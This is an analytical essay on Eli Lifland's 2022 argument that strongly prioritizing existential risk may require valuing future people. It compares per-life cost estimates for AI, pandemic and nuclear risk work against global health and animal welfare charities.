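# Eli Lifland's argument that prioritizing existential risk may require caring about future people

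## The claim that existential risk matters without longtermism

Effective altruism is a movement of donors, researchers and charity workers who look for the uses of money and time that do the most good. Its members disagree about how much the case for preventing human extinction depends on caring about people who do not exist yet. By August 2022, several popular posts had argued or implied that preventing extinction, especially extinction caused by AI, is a priority even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. The forecaster Eli Lifland was sceptical of this claim, and that month he published *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* on the Effective Altruism Forum ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), with rough estimates of the alternatives' cost-effectiveness.

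The dispute arises because effective altruists compare causes by good done per dollar, even causes that have little in common. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, gives the standard example in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. It estimates that government bodies in rich countries will spend over $1 million to save a life. GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, has found some that can save a child's life for about $3,000, so the same money can save some 300 times as many lives. One campaign against caged eggs cost around $85 million over ten years and spared about a billion chickens a life in cages. Comparing that with saving children's lives requires a moral weight, a figure for how much an animal's welfare counts relative to a human's.

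Because a catastrophe may never happen, the benefit of a project to prevent it has to be measured in expected lives saved. This is the number of people who would die multiplied by the amount the project lowers the probability of the catastrophe. Dividing the project's cost by the expected lives saved gives a cost per life saved, which can be compared with GiveWell's.

### The terms

An existential risk is the risk of an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's potential. Lifland treats it in his calculations as the death of everyone alive. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills a large share of humanity but from which civilization would probably recover. How much the difference matters depends on whether future people count. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilization recovers, with one that kills everybody.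 Extinction is about 1% worse if only people alive today count. It is vastly worse if everyone who might have lived afterwards counts too, because another 100 million years would hold a million generations at one per century.

Longtermism is the view that future generations should weigh heavily in decisions made now. The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped to coin the word, distinguishes two versions in a comment on Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). Under plain longtermism, protecting the interests of future generations is *a* key moral priority, while under strong longtermism it is *the* key priority. MacAskill prefers to promote the weaker view, partly because he is more confident of it and partly because he thinks the two lead to the same actions most of the time.

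A near-termist, by contrast, chooses causes by their effects on beings alive now or soon. One reason to do so is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people, often only those who already exist. On such a view, if humanity goes extinct, the fact that later generations are never born harms no one. Not all near-termists hold this view, and many care somewhat about people several generations from now. Lifland tests the strict case, in which future people have no moral weight.

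### Three posts from 2022

In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (February 2022), Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, argued that two beliefs are enough to justify most of what effective altruism asks people to do: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that a biological catastrophe has at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was higher, probably 10–20%. Nanda was not a longtermist, and described himself as highly sceptical of total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, however many people share it) and vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views. He thought these disagreements had basically no important implications for his actions.

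Much of Nanda's concern was with teaching. Introductory courses on effective altruism opened with the moral value of the far future, and newcomers got stuck there, even though they would still have to accept the factual case about AI before acting on it. This is a sensible complaint about the order of topics, but it is incomplete as an argument about priorities, because we can't infer from the probability of disaster how much a dollar or a year of work would change it. Readers on the Forum objected at once that an important problem is not enough without a plan that lowers the 1%. Nanda allowed that someone could accept his arguments and still reasonably think global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem.

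In April 2022 Alexander, a widely read blogger, argued that longtermism sometimes reaches different conclusions from what he called "thoughtful short-termism", but rarely in ways that affect practice. He thought so partly because the disasters in question could come soon. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and noted that the typical biosecurity grant targets pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years. If the disasters are that close, most of the people they would kill are already alive.

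Alexander did try to construct a case in which near-termists and longtermists would differ. Suppose a donor can either lift 1 billion people out of poverty for certain or gain a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth, and that poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Each option is then worth 100 million lives, so the near-termist is indifferent, while the longtermist strongly prefers to prevent the war. Alexander thought the example artificial, since nobody can guarantee a billion people an escape from poverty, and turned to realistic prices. With about 7 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives. Saving that many through GiveWell's charities costs about $30 million. A near-termist should therefore prefer existential risk work whenever $30 million reduces the risk by more than 0.0001%, and Alexander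 thought it could probably do much better than that.

Alexander's conclusion depends on that "probably". His calculation correctly identifies the exchange rate at which a near-termist should switch causes, but he offered no evidence about whether real projects fall above or below it. MacAskill had a different worry. He was inclined to doubt that near-termists and longtermists agree on what is best to do, and he called any such agreement fragile, since it could vanish as more money entered the field or the evidence changed. People drawn in by the fear of dying soon might also notice how much an AI that worked as intended could do for them, judge the danger small by comparison, and want to speed AI up.

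In July 2022, a pseudonymous 23-year-old man in Britain estimated his own chance of dying from AI, in a post that Lifland also answers. He combined Cotra's year-by-year probabilities for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) with a 7.9% chance, from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, that its arrival leads to existential catastrophe. He used British actuarial tables for his chance of dying from anything else. Over thirty years, he got 3.7% for AI and 5.3% for everything else, so if he died in that period, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause.

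A commenter noticed a small error: the sum included deaths from AI in years by which the author would already have died of something else. The commenter's larger point was that dying young is unlikely even on these assumptions. The two figures add up to 9%. The author conceded that the result probably gives no selfish reason to work on AI safety, because one person's effort changes the risk so little. He wanted to show that AI is a danger to people now living, and he did if one accepts the two reports. He did not calculate the cost of reducing that danger.

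### The cost-benefit version

Carl Shulman, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already made the argument in monetary terms in a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. American agencies would spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life, which makes the death of all Americans a loss of about $1,300 trillion. The philosopher Toby Ord puts existential risk over the next century at one in six. Reducing that risk by a relative 1% would then be worth up to $2.2 trillion to the United States, counting only American lives. Shulman thought the cost would be far lower, with a ratio of benefits to costs probably above 1,000 to 1.

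Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley later developed this argument into a careful and much more cautious analysis, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They ask whether a package of preventive measures passes the test that American regulators already apply to road safety and pollution rules. It circulated in 2024 as a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Oxford University Press published it in September 2025 as chapter 16 of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. Lifland wrote in 2022, before the paper circulated, so he was responding to the interview.

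Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which includes both extinction and disasters from which humanity recovers. They use Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Treated as independent, these combine to about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. Such an event would kill at least five in every nine people, so an American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

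They put the cost below $400 billion over ten years. Nearly all of the itemised spending goes on pandemics: the biodefence plans in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended to a full decade, and a national network to monitor waterways and wastewater for signs of new pathogens. Measures against nuclear war and work on AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion each.

They then assume that the package cuts the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 1.85% to 1.75%. To value the result they use the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small dangers. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That is the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses. The rest is multiplication:

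- A cut of 0.1 percentage points, times five-ninths, lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people that is 181,500 expected lives.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, on the pessimistic assumption that all the costs fall now and all the benefits arrive at the end, they are worth $646 billion.
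- About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, which leaves about $517 billion for them alone.

Even the last figure exceeds $400 billion, so the package passes without counting benefits to future people or foreigners. The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This is an appeal to plausibility, and they admit that a full defence would need more room. But on their other assumptions, the package needs to remove only about 0.06 percentage points, roughly a thirtieth of the decade's risk, to break even. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which raises the ratio of benefits to costs above 5. Using the Department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and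 a 3% discount rate as well raises it above 20. They add that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by making outbreaks on the scale of COVID-19 rarer, so the case for most of the package hardly depends on extinction.

Shulman and Thornley care about future people but leave them out of their argument for a political reason. They argue that the case from future generations "overshoots": if the absence of those generations would be an overwhelming loss, even a tiny reduction in existential risk would justify almost any sacrifice by the living, including deep cuts to pensions and medical care, and no democratic government could keep that up. They also think a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much as one that also counted future people, because returns to further spending fall steeply. For example, if there is a 10% chance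 that an engineered pathogen starts an outbreak and a 10% chance that the outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, the combined risk is 1%. If safer laboratories would halve the first chance and better detection would halve the second, either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only a further quarter of a point.

A government that counts present deaths and a strong longtermist would still rank some priorities differently. Refuges in which a small group could outlast a catastrophe and rebuild would matter more to the longtermist, because they would do a great deal for humanity's future but very little for most people now alive. Preventing nuclear war would rank higher for the government, because Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5% but the chance of one that ends humanity's prospects at only 0.1%.

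### What a donor has to show

The weakest claim in the debate is that existential risk deserves more effort than it gets, which both longtermists and their critics can accept. MacAskill, despite his doubts about Alexander's essay, thinks a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. A stronger claim is that existential risk work passes a government's cost-benefit test, meaning that its benefits to citizens exceed its costs when each life is valued at several million dollars. Shulman and Thornley make a good case for this. But these arguments do not establish that existential risk work is the best use of a donor's money. A donor can spend anywhere in the world, so the work would have to do more good than the best charity available.

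A policy can easily pass a government's cost-benefit test and still be a more expensive way to save lives than global health work. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, spending $400 billion would cut the risk of an event that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. This cost is well within what American regulators accept, but it is about eighteen times the $4,500 that Lifland, following GiveWell, took as the cost of saving a life through global health work in 2022. On Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life, which is still more than three times Lifland's figure. These are averages over a large package designed for a government, and the best projects within it may be far cheaper, so the comparison does not settle what a donor should do.

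Lifland disputed only the claim about donors. He liked Shulman's argument "in its own right" but objected that people deciding how to use their own money and time should compare existential risk work with the best opportunities anywhere, whatever the American government is willing to pay. One commenter on his post agreed that the government should spend more to protect its own citizens but doubted that near-termists should donate to the cause. To decide whether to donate, a donor needs to know how much it costs to save a life through existential risk work. Nanda and the pseudonymous author had not offered a figure, and Alexander had only guessed that it was low.

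## Lifland's calculation and what he concludes from it

Lifland set out to estimate the missing price and compare it with the price of the alternatives. He called his sums a quick first pass and invited others to improve them. The argument of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* has three premises and a conclusion in two steps:

1. Assume, for the sake of the test, that future people have no moral weight.
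2. For each cause, estimate what it costs to save one present human life, or to do an equal amount of good for animals.
3. The estimates for existential risk work come out close to those for the best alternatives, given how uncertain all of them are.
4. So someone who gives no weight to future people has no clear reason to rank existential risk work far above the rest.
5. Anyone who does rank it far above the rest may therefore need to care about future people. Otherwise they must defend claims that are not obvious, about how cheaply money reduces the risks and how much animals count.

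Counting future people would break such a tie, since bed nets and better conditions on farms do little to change whether later generations exist.

### The formula and its inputs

Lifland's formula for the risk rows is

cost per life saved = C / (N × p × r)

where C is the money spent, N the number of people the catastrophe would kill, p its probability and r the fraction of that probability that the money removes. If the cut is already in percentage points, it takes the place of p × r.

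For AI, Lifland started from an 80,000 Hours estimate, made several years earlier, that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. He did not know how many years of spending this would take, so he assumed thirty, for a total of $3 billion. He was also unsure whether the 1% was relative or absolute, and chose relative as the more reasonable reading. An early 80,000 Hours profile by Robert Wiblin uses different sums but is consistent with that reading. Wiblin thought that doubling the effort, when the field received about $10 million a year, would cut "the size of the existing risk" by around 1%. Using Ord's 10% estimate of the risk, Lifland's $3 billion would save 8 billion × 0.1 × 0.01 = 8 million expected lives, at $375 each. If the 1% were absolute, the cost would be $37.50 per life.

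Lifland based his figure for biological risk on *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They began with a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They estimated that a century of this protection would cost about $250 billion. They assumed it would cut the risk of extinction by only 1%, because a pathogen that could kill everyone would probably be designed to overcome medical countermeasures. Lifland combined their figures with Ord's 3% and got 2.4 million expected lives saved at $104,167 each, about 23 times the cost of saving a life through global health.

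Lifland put $1,000 in his table instead of that number. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had called their 1% conservative, so he supposed that the true cost might be ten to a hundred times lower. He took the most optimistic end of that range because work against the worst pandemics probably also prevents deaths from smaller, more likely ones.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie had already tried something close to the near-termist's test. They discounted future benefits at 1% a year, which largely removes distant generations from the sum, and took the risk of extinction from an informal survey of experts. On those assumptions, saving a year of life cost between $770 and $30,000. With two more conservative models of the risk, it cost at least $110,000, and they accepted that basic healthcare was the better purchase in that case.

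For existential risk in general, Lifland used a funding target from *.01% Fund* (2022). In it, Linch, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, proposed a fund for projects that could, if all went well, lower existential risk by more than 0.01 percentage points. The proposed price was $100 million to $1 billion per 0.01 points. A reduction of 0.01 points saves 800,000 of 8 billion people in expectation, so each life costs between $125 and $1,250. Linch thought this price worth paying, but that does not show that such projects are available at that price. Linch later described the figures as "relatively off-the-cuff".

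Lifland included nuclear war in the table as a global catastrophic risk, to test whether a near-termist has reason to care about extinction in particular. 80,000 Hours put the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years between 10% and 85%, and Lifland used 40%. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez had estimated that a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people on average, usually without ending humanity's prospects. Lifland knew of no estimate of how much it would cost to reduce the risk, so he borrowed from the biological case and assumed that $25 billion would remove 1% of the risk, which gives $1,250 per life saved. He described this as the same tractability, but $25 billion is a tenth of the published biological figure, while his biological estimate of $1,000 per life implies about a hundredth of that figure. The same adjustment in both rows would have lowered the nuclear estimate to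 $125 per life.

Lifland did not need the formula for the other two rows. The $4,500 for global health came from GiveWell. For animal welfare, he divided that figure by ten, because a Forum post had estimated that animal welfare work may be about ten times as effective. He warned that the result was especially rough because it depends so heavily on moral weights between species.

| Work | Inputs | Cost per present life saved, or equivalent | Times cheaper than global health |
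|---|---|---|---|
| General existential risk | $100 million to $1 billion; 8 billion people; cut of 0.01 percentage points | $125 to $1,250 | 3.6 to 36 |
| AI | $3 billion; 8 billion people; 10% risk; 1% relative cut | $375 | 12 |
| Animal welfare | One tenth of the global health figure | $450 | 10 |
| Biological risk | Published $104,167, made about 100 times more optimistic | $1,000 | 4.5 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion; 5 billion people; 40% risk; 1% relative cut | $1,250 | 3.6 |
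| Global health | GiveWell's estimate | $4,500 | 1 |

### How close the results are

Lifland describes existential risk work as "approximately" as cost-effective as the alternatives. At face value, the table shows a larger difference than that word suggests, with every existential risk row beating global health by a factor of about 4 to 36. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest donors in effective altruism, objected on Twitter that "merely 4-20X better" was hardly a decisive argument against existential risk work.

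Lifland's defence, in a footnote he added later, is that by "approximately" he meant within one or two orders of magnitude. He agreed that such a gap would be a huge deal if the estimates were robust, but thought they were too fragile for it to matter. The estimate in the biological row is indeed fragile, since a single judgement changed it by a factor of a hundred.

The fragility of the AI figure is not enough to support Lifland's conclusion. If the figure is as likely to be too high as too low, a donor who wants to save the most lives in expectation should still act on the best guess, which favours AI over bed nets by twelve to one. Rejecting that guess requires a reason to think that such shaky estimates tend to overstate the value of existential risk work. Lifland gives a partial one. He had seen people he respected, working on AI risk, give much higher estimates of its tractability than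 80,000 Hours did. He was sceptical of these, because believing that one's work matters helps with motivation and because people who think a problem is tractable are the ones who choose to work on it. His own guess was, if anything, more pessimistic than 80,000 Hours'.

The estimates are closer in the comparisons with animal welfare and nuclear war: AI is at $375 and animal welfare at $450, while biological risk is at $1,000 and nuclear war at $1,250. A near-termist who accepts the moral weights behind the animal figure has no strong reason to prefer AI safety to farm reform. One who cares about how many people a catastrophe would kill has little reason to put engineered pandemics ahead of nuclear war, even though most nuclear wars would leave humanity able to recover.

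The argument is weakest against a near-termist who gives animals little or no weight and trusts the numbers. For that person, AI comes out ahead of global health in the table by a factor of twelve and ahead of nuclear war by a factor of three, without counting future people. Lifland allows for this by saying that *strongly* prioritizing existential risk *may* require caring about future people, and that otherwise the case depends on claims that need defending. He also distinguishes the best opportunities within a cause from the last dollar spent on it. Early funding for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, probably did far more than the average grant. The table's figures are for donations, so a person with an unusual talent for AI safety research might do more good in that field than they suggest. When a commenter asked whether the figures meant that all the movement's money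 should go to AI, Lifland replied that they were much too rough to imply that.

### Suspicious convergence

Lifland had doubted the popular claim before he did the calculation. It seemed too convenient to him that people should work on existential risk whether they value future people equally or not at all. He called this "suspicious convergence", a phrase from *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, an essay by the doctor and effective altruist Gregory Lewis. In Lewis's example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver says that the opera is best for that too.

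Lewis's point is partly statistical. Two standards can be correlated and still rank different options first. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but the champion sprinter is not the champion discus thrower. Athletes at the top train for one event at the expense of the other, and with so many good throwers, chance alone will usually put somebody else first. The same option is more likely to come first by both standards when there are few options, when the correlation is strong, or when a few options are far better than the rest. Otherwise, a person who finds their favourite cause winning by every standard should suspect that they looked for reasons to support it. Lewis adds that a biased person can still be right.

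Lewis had also applied the thought to extinction. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), he counted only the years that living people would lose, about 32 each on average. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century and a project costing $1 billion a year that would cut this risk by a relative 1%. His model gave a mean cost of about $9,200 per year of life, which he thought good value by the standards of healthcare in rich countries but worse than the best global health work. He thought reducing existential risk was unlikely to be the most cost-effective option on a person-affecting view, and added that "we should be suspicious if it were". A commenter on the same post assumed a 10% risk of extinction from AI, which $1 billion would cut by a relative 1%. This is Lifland's AI calculation at a third of the cost, and it gives $125 per life. The commenter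 concluded that AI was a better cause than poverty even for helping the present generation.

*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, another Forum post, collects reasons to expect the convergence rather than be suspicious of it. One is the size of the risk. If Ord's estimate of one in six per century is right and the risk is steady, a person's yearly chance of dying in an existential catastrophe is about 1 in 600, some thirty times the chance of dying from malaria. This is a good reason to expect existential risk to rank high by both standards. Whether it ranks first by both depends on how much it costs to reduce. Neither the size of the risk nor Lewis's warning establishes that cost, but the warning gave Lifland a reason to check it instead of assuming that the two standards agree.

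### His answers to earlier authors

Alexander's near-termist breaks even at a price of $30 million for a 0.0001% reduction. Lifland converted this to Linch's units and got $3 billion for a 0.01% reduction. That is only three times the top of Linch's range, $1 billion, which an ambitious new fund hoped to achieve. Because these estimates are so rough, Lifland saw no basis for saying that the money could "probably do much better".

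In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander also doubted that anyone would face such a choice, partly because nobody can reliably calculate probabilities that small. Lifland agreed that they can't be calculated precisely but thought people couldn't avoid such choices. Anyone's best guess would be that a day's work by an average AI safety researcher changes the risk by 0.0001% or much less, and people still have to decide whether to do that work.

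Lifland objected that neither Nanda nor the man who had estimated his own chance of dying from AI compared AI safety with other causes. He also objected to arguments from personal danger, because people who cared only about themselves and their families would do better to enjoy their lives than to spend them on AI alignment. And he found it odd to care equally about everyone alive but not at all about anyone later. He drew on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had called the theory of self-interest "incompletely relative" because it favours one person over all others but treats every moment of that person's life alike. Lifland asked why someone who ignores people distant in time should care so much about people distant in space.

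Lifland also credited Anthony DiGiovanni, who had reached a similar conclusion in June 2022, writing in *antimonyanthony's Quick takes* that longtermism "is not redundant". DiGiovanni thought it plausible that alignment researchers and people working on governance would prevent extinction, but he had seen no compelling estimate that another dollar or hour spent on alignment could compete, for a near-termist, with GiveWell's charities or work against factory farming. Lifland's table gives such an estimate, and its figure for AI is competitive with both, so the two agree less on this point than their conclusions suggest.

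DiGiovanni's more important reason, which does not depend on prices, is that some longtermist projects do little for present people even when they succeed. These projects aim to shape the values that will govern the far future, or to prevent suffering on a vast scale long after everyone now living is dead. DiGiovanni argued that near-term and long-term priorities do not conveniently coincide for a longtermist whose main concern is to prevent such suffering.

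### Two meanings of "longtermism"

Although Lifland thought that concern for future people may be necessary, he disliked the word "longtermism" because people take it to mean trying to influence events far in the future, such as through a convoluted scheme to change what happens in a hundred years. They reasonably object that nobody can predict so far ahead. But longtermists mostly care about the long-run effects of events that may happen soon. An AI takeover could be ten or twenty years away, and it would matter for as long as humanity might otherwise have lasted.

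The confusion can make longtermists seem to contradict themselves when they play down the climate of the next century because they expect advanced AI to arrive first. Others insist that AI safety "is not longtermist", which is true if the word refers to when the danger comes, but Lifland thought it probably false if the word refers to why people rank the danger above everything else.

Lifland advised talking about existential and catastrophic risks before using the word "longtermism", which is close to what Alexander and Nanda wanted. But he would also tell newcomers that these risks get such priority partly because humanity could have a long future if it avoids them. He suggested climate change as an example of something people already care about for the sake of later generations. In the comments, he said that leaving out the long future felt somewhat dishonest to him, particularly when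 trying to persuade someone to work on the risks directly.

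## Whether the estimates support the conclusion

The AI row depends mostly on the cost of removing 1% of the risk. Lifland estimated that this would take $3 billion and save 8 million expected lives. Saving 8 million lives through global health work such as bed nets, at $4,500 each, would cost $36 billion. Doing the same amount of good for animals through farm reform, at his estimate of $450 for the equivalent of one life, would cost $3.6 billion. AI safety work could therefore cost twelve times as much as he assumed and still match bed nets, but if it cost just 20% more, it would only match farm reform.

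### The price of reducing the risk from AI

Some grantmakers thought $3 billion was far too low. Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants in AI governance at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote on Twitter that the tractability of AI risk was "substantially lower" than the 80,000 Hours estimate, given the projects available to fund. He concluded that a donor may need to value future people for AI work to beat bed nets, though perhaps not for it to pass a government's cost-benefit test. Muehlhauser gave no number, and bed nets would come out ahead only if tractability were less than a twelfth of the estimate. Still, his judgment carries some weight, because his job was to look for such projects and the bias that Lifland suspected in people who work on AI risk would have made him more optimistic.

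Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought that existential risk was cheap to reduce at first but would become more expensive. In an autumn 2021 newsletter, he had calculated that lowering the risk by one percentage point saves present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities if it costs less than $234 billion. One point is worth about 78 million lives, so the threshold is $3,000 per life. Todd thought the first point might cost as little as $10 billion, or about $130 per life. Another might cost $100 billion or more, which would make it at best about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities.

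In a comment on Lifland's post, Todd guessed that people would spend at least tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the next few decades. He estimated that the returns on further donations would be a tenth to a hundredth of those on the first billion. At that level, a strict near-termist could easily prefer to buy bed nets.

Lifland found this plausible but not obvious. Returns diminish when early funding goes to the easiest opportunities, and he doubted that AI safety, a field without an agreed method, had offered many easy ones. He was also unsure whether past work, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm. This reply does little to support the near-termist case, because if early funding achieved so little, the 80,000 Hours estimate was too optimistic from the start.

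Others in the thread favoured logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk, so a field that has spent ten times as much gets a tenth as much from its next dollar. Todd's full penalty would raise the cost in Lifland's row from $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500, mostly above the cost of saving a life with bed nets. Applying the full penalty probably overcorrects, because Lifland's $3 billion already includes spending beyond the cheap first billion. One commenter had worked on cost-effectiveness models that assumed logarithmic returns. In those models, AI safety saved present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities, but only for roughly the first $3 billion.

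Lewis's earlier estimate, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (April 2018), shows how much the price matters. He calculated that if everyone died tomorrow, they would lose 247 billion years of life, or 32.5 years each. In his model, each billion dollars spent on prevention saves about 330,000 years of life, or roughly $3,000 per year. The mean he reported is higher, at $9,200 (range $1,500 to $26,000), probably because he averaged the cost over many simulated cases and the expensive ones pulled it up. A donor who wants to save the most years in expectation should use the $3,000 figure.

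Even $3,000 per year of life is expensive by the standards of global health. Saving a child from malaria for $4,500 costs about $75 per year of life if the child lives another sixty years. Lifland's $375 per life, spread over 32.5 years, comes to about $12 per year. His figure is about 260 times lower than Lewis's, and almost all of the gap comes from two inputs. Lifland assumes a risk ten times higher, and he puts the cost of the 1% cut at $3 billion, while Lewis puts it at $1 billion every year for a century. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis described his inputs as conservative by the standards of effective altruists who worked on the far future. He added that anyone who thought the risk ten times smaller, or ten times harder to reduce, would mostly be disagreeing with him about facts, not about population ethics. His disagreement with Lifland is also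 mostly about facts, since both calculations count only people now alive.

### Funding bars and weak evidence

The row for general existential risk has a different problem. A commenter pointed out that it uses a proposed willingness to pay, not a measured cost, and suspected that the proposal already assumed longtermism.

Linch Zhang, who had proposed the figures, answered that they came from asking how much money longtermist donors had and how best to divide it. Zhang accepted a moderate penalty because some of the most promising projects would help civilization recover from a catastrophe rather than prevent most of the deaths. But Zhang did not think Lifland's use of the figures was clearly wrong. Zhang would not be very surprised if work on catastrophic risk was better than global health work even at saving present lives, since GiveWell had considered only interventions backed by extensive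 evidence, while people working on catastrophic risk were willing to back strange and uncertain ideas.

Zhang thought the main question was how much to "penalize for (lack of) rigor". GiveWell's estimates represent years of work, while Zhang's came largely from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking, followed by a few days of less careful thought and conversation. Better evidence is hard to get. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to set a funding bar, rules out randomised trials as impossible and gives direct estimates of the reduction in risk only a "maybe".

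Penalizing an estimate for weak evidence usually means moving it part of the way back towards what one would have expected without that evidence. Suppose a donor moves the AI figure halfway back on a logarithmic scale. If the donor had expected AI work to be about as good as bed nets, $375 per life becomes about $1,300, and AI work is still cheaper than bed nets. If the donor had expected it to cost $100,000 per life, the result is about $6,100, and bed nets are cheaper. The second expectation is more reasonable for an untested project, because bed nets were the best option found in a long search and most ways of spending money cost far more per life saved. So the fragility that Lifland stressed can reverse the ranking, but only if the donor starts with a pessimistic expectation, which he did not argue for.

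Several economists have since made strong cases for spending more on AI safety, also based on what society should be willing to pay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents a model of growth under advanced AI in which a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove a risk of about 1%. In a 2026 article from Stanford's business school, the economist Charles Jones values an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), who posts as Midtermist12, had already answered this kind of reasoning in October 2025, much as Lifland had answered Shulman. The reader pointed out that GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than $10 million.

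### Pandemics and nuclear war

Lifland's figures are $1,000 for biological risk and $1,250 for nuclear war, but the nuclear figure falls to $125 if it gets the same hundredfold adjustment as the biological one.

The nuclear estimate also contains an error in the opposite direction. Lifland multiplied a 40% chance of *any* nuclear war by 5 billion deaths, which is Rodriguez's average for a *full-scale* war. With Ord's 5% chance of a full-scale war, $25 billion saves 2.5 million lives at $10,000 each, leaving out deaths in smaller wars. Making both corrections gives $1,000, the same as the biological figure. The two errors nearly cancel, so the near-tie remains, but it now depends on a hundredfold adjustment in both rows. With a tenfold adjustment in both, each cause costs about $10,000 per life and is less cost-effective than bed nets.

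Some commenters thought Lifland had understated the value of work on pandemics, because it also prevents smaller outbreaks. The best example is vaccine technology, which helped against COVID-19. Researchers credit the vaccines with saving about 20 million lives. This is an advantage for a near-termist, but Lifland had already used it to justify choosing $1,000 over $10,000, so adding it again would count it twice.

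### Who is alive to benefit

If only people alive today matter, a catastrophe counts for less the later it happens. Lifland multiplied risks over a century by the whole present population, but few of today's adults will be alive in 2100, and those who are will have little time left. A commenter noted that this makes all his existential risk figures too favourable. The correction is large for a danger spread evenly over the century and small for one that arrives within ten years, so it weakens the biological and nuclear estimates more than the AI estimate.

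Counting lives also makes existential risk work look better than counting years of life would. Malaria programmes mostly save young children, who may have sixty years ahead of them, while the average person killed in a global catastrophe would lose about half that. If we count years instead, AI's advantage over global health in Lifland's table falls from a factor of twelve to about six and a half.

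The estimates could favour AI far more if they counted the extremely long and happy lives that, as Lewis mentioned, some survivors might enjoy. A commenter on Lifland's post proposed a model in which people now alive could live for a trillion years if AI goes well, so nearly all the value at stake for them lies in that outcome. Another replied that hardly anyone wants a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of living ten million times as long and immediate death otherwise. Someone who values present people's lives in a way those people would reject can't easily claim to act on their behalf.

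The comparison with farm animal reform also depends on how much weight someone gives to future beings. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so a campaign against cages usually helps hens that have not yet hatched. Someone who gives no weight to beings not yet alive should therefore give almost nothing to farm reform, which removes AI's closest rival from the comparison. But few people hold that view. Most near-termists care about beings who will exist soon whatever we do, so the $450 figure is still relevant for them.

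The weight that figure deserves depends on how much a hen's welfare matters. One commenter said that Lifland's source had scaled moral weight by neuron count, which is close to the most pessimistic plausible method, and that farm reform could be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as existential risk work. Rethink Priorities (2026), which launched a fund in May 2026 to divide donations among all these causes, gave a more recent estimate of what campaigns achieve. In the discussion of its *Cross-Cause Fund: our first distribution round*, staff explained that they had combined two figures for the charity The Humane League. One was an outside evaluator's estimate of 11 hens helped per dollar. The other was the charity's own count of 2, which staff adjusted upwards for reforms that the campaigns had brought forward and then cut by 70% because the next dollar achieves less than the average one.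 The combined estimate was 10 hens per dollar, with a range from 3.6 to 29.

At that rate, $450 helps 4,500 hens. For this to equal sixty years of human life, sparing one hen from a cage has to be worth about five days of a person's life. A donor who thinks it is worth half a day would put the cost of the same benefit at $4,500, equal to global health, while one who thinks it is worth fifty days would put it at $45, lower than every existential risk estimate in the table.

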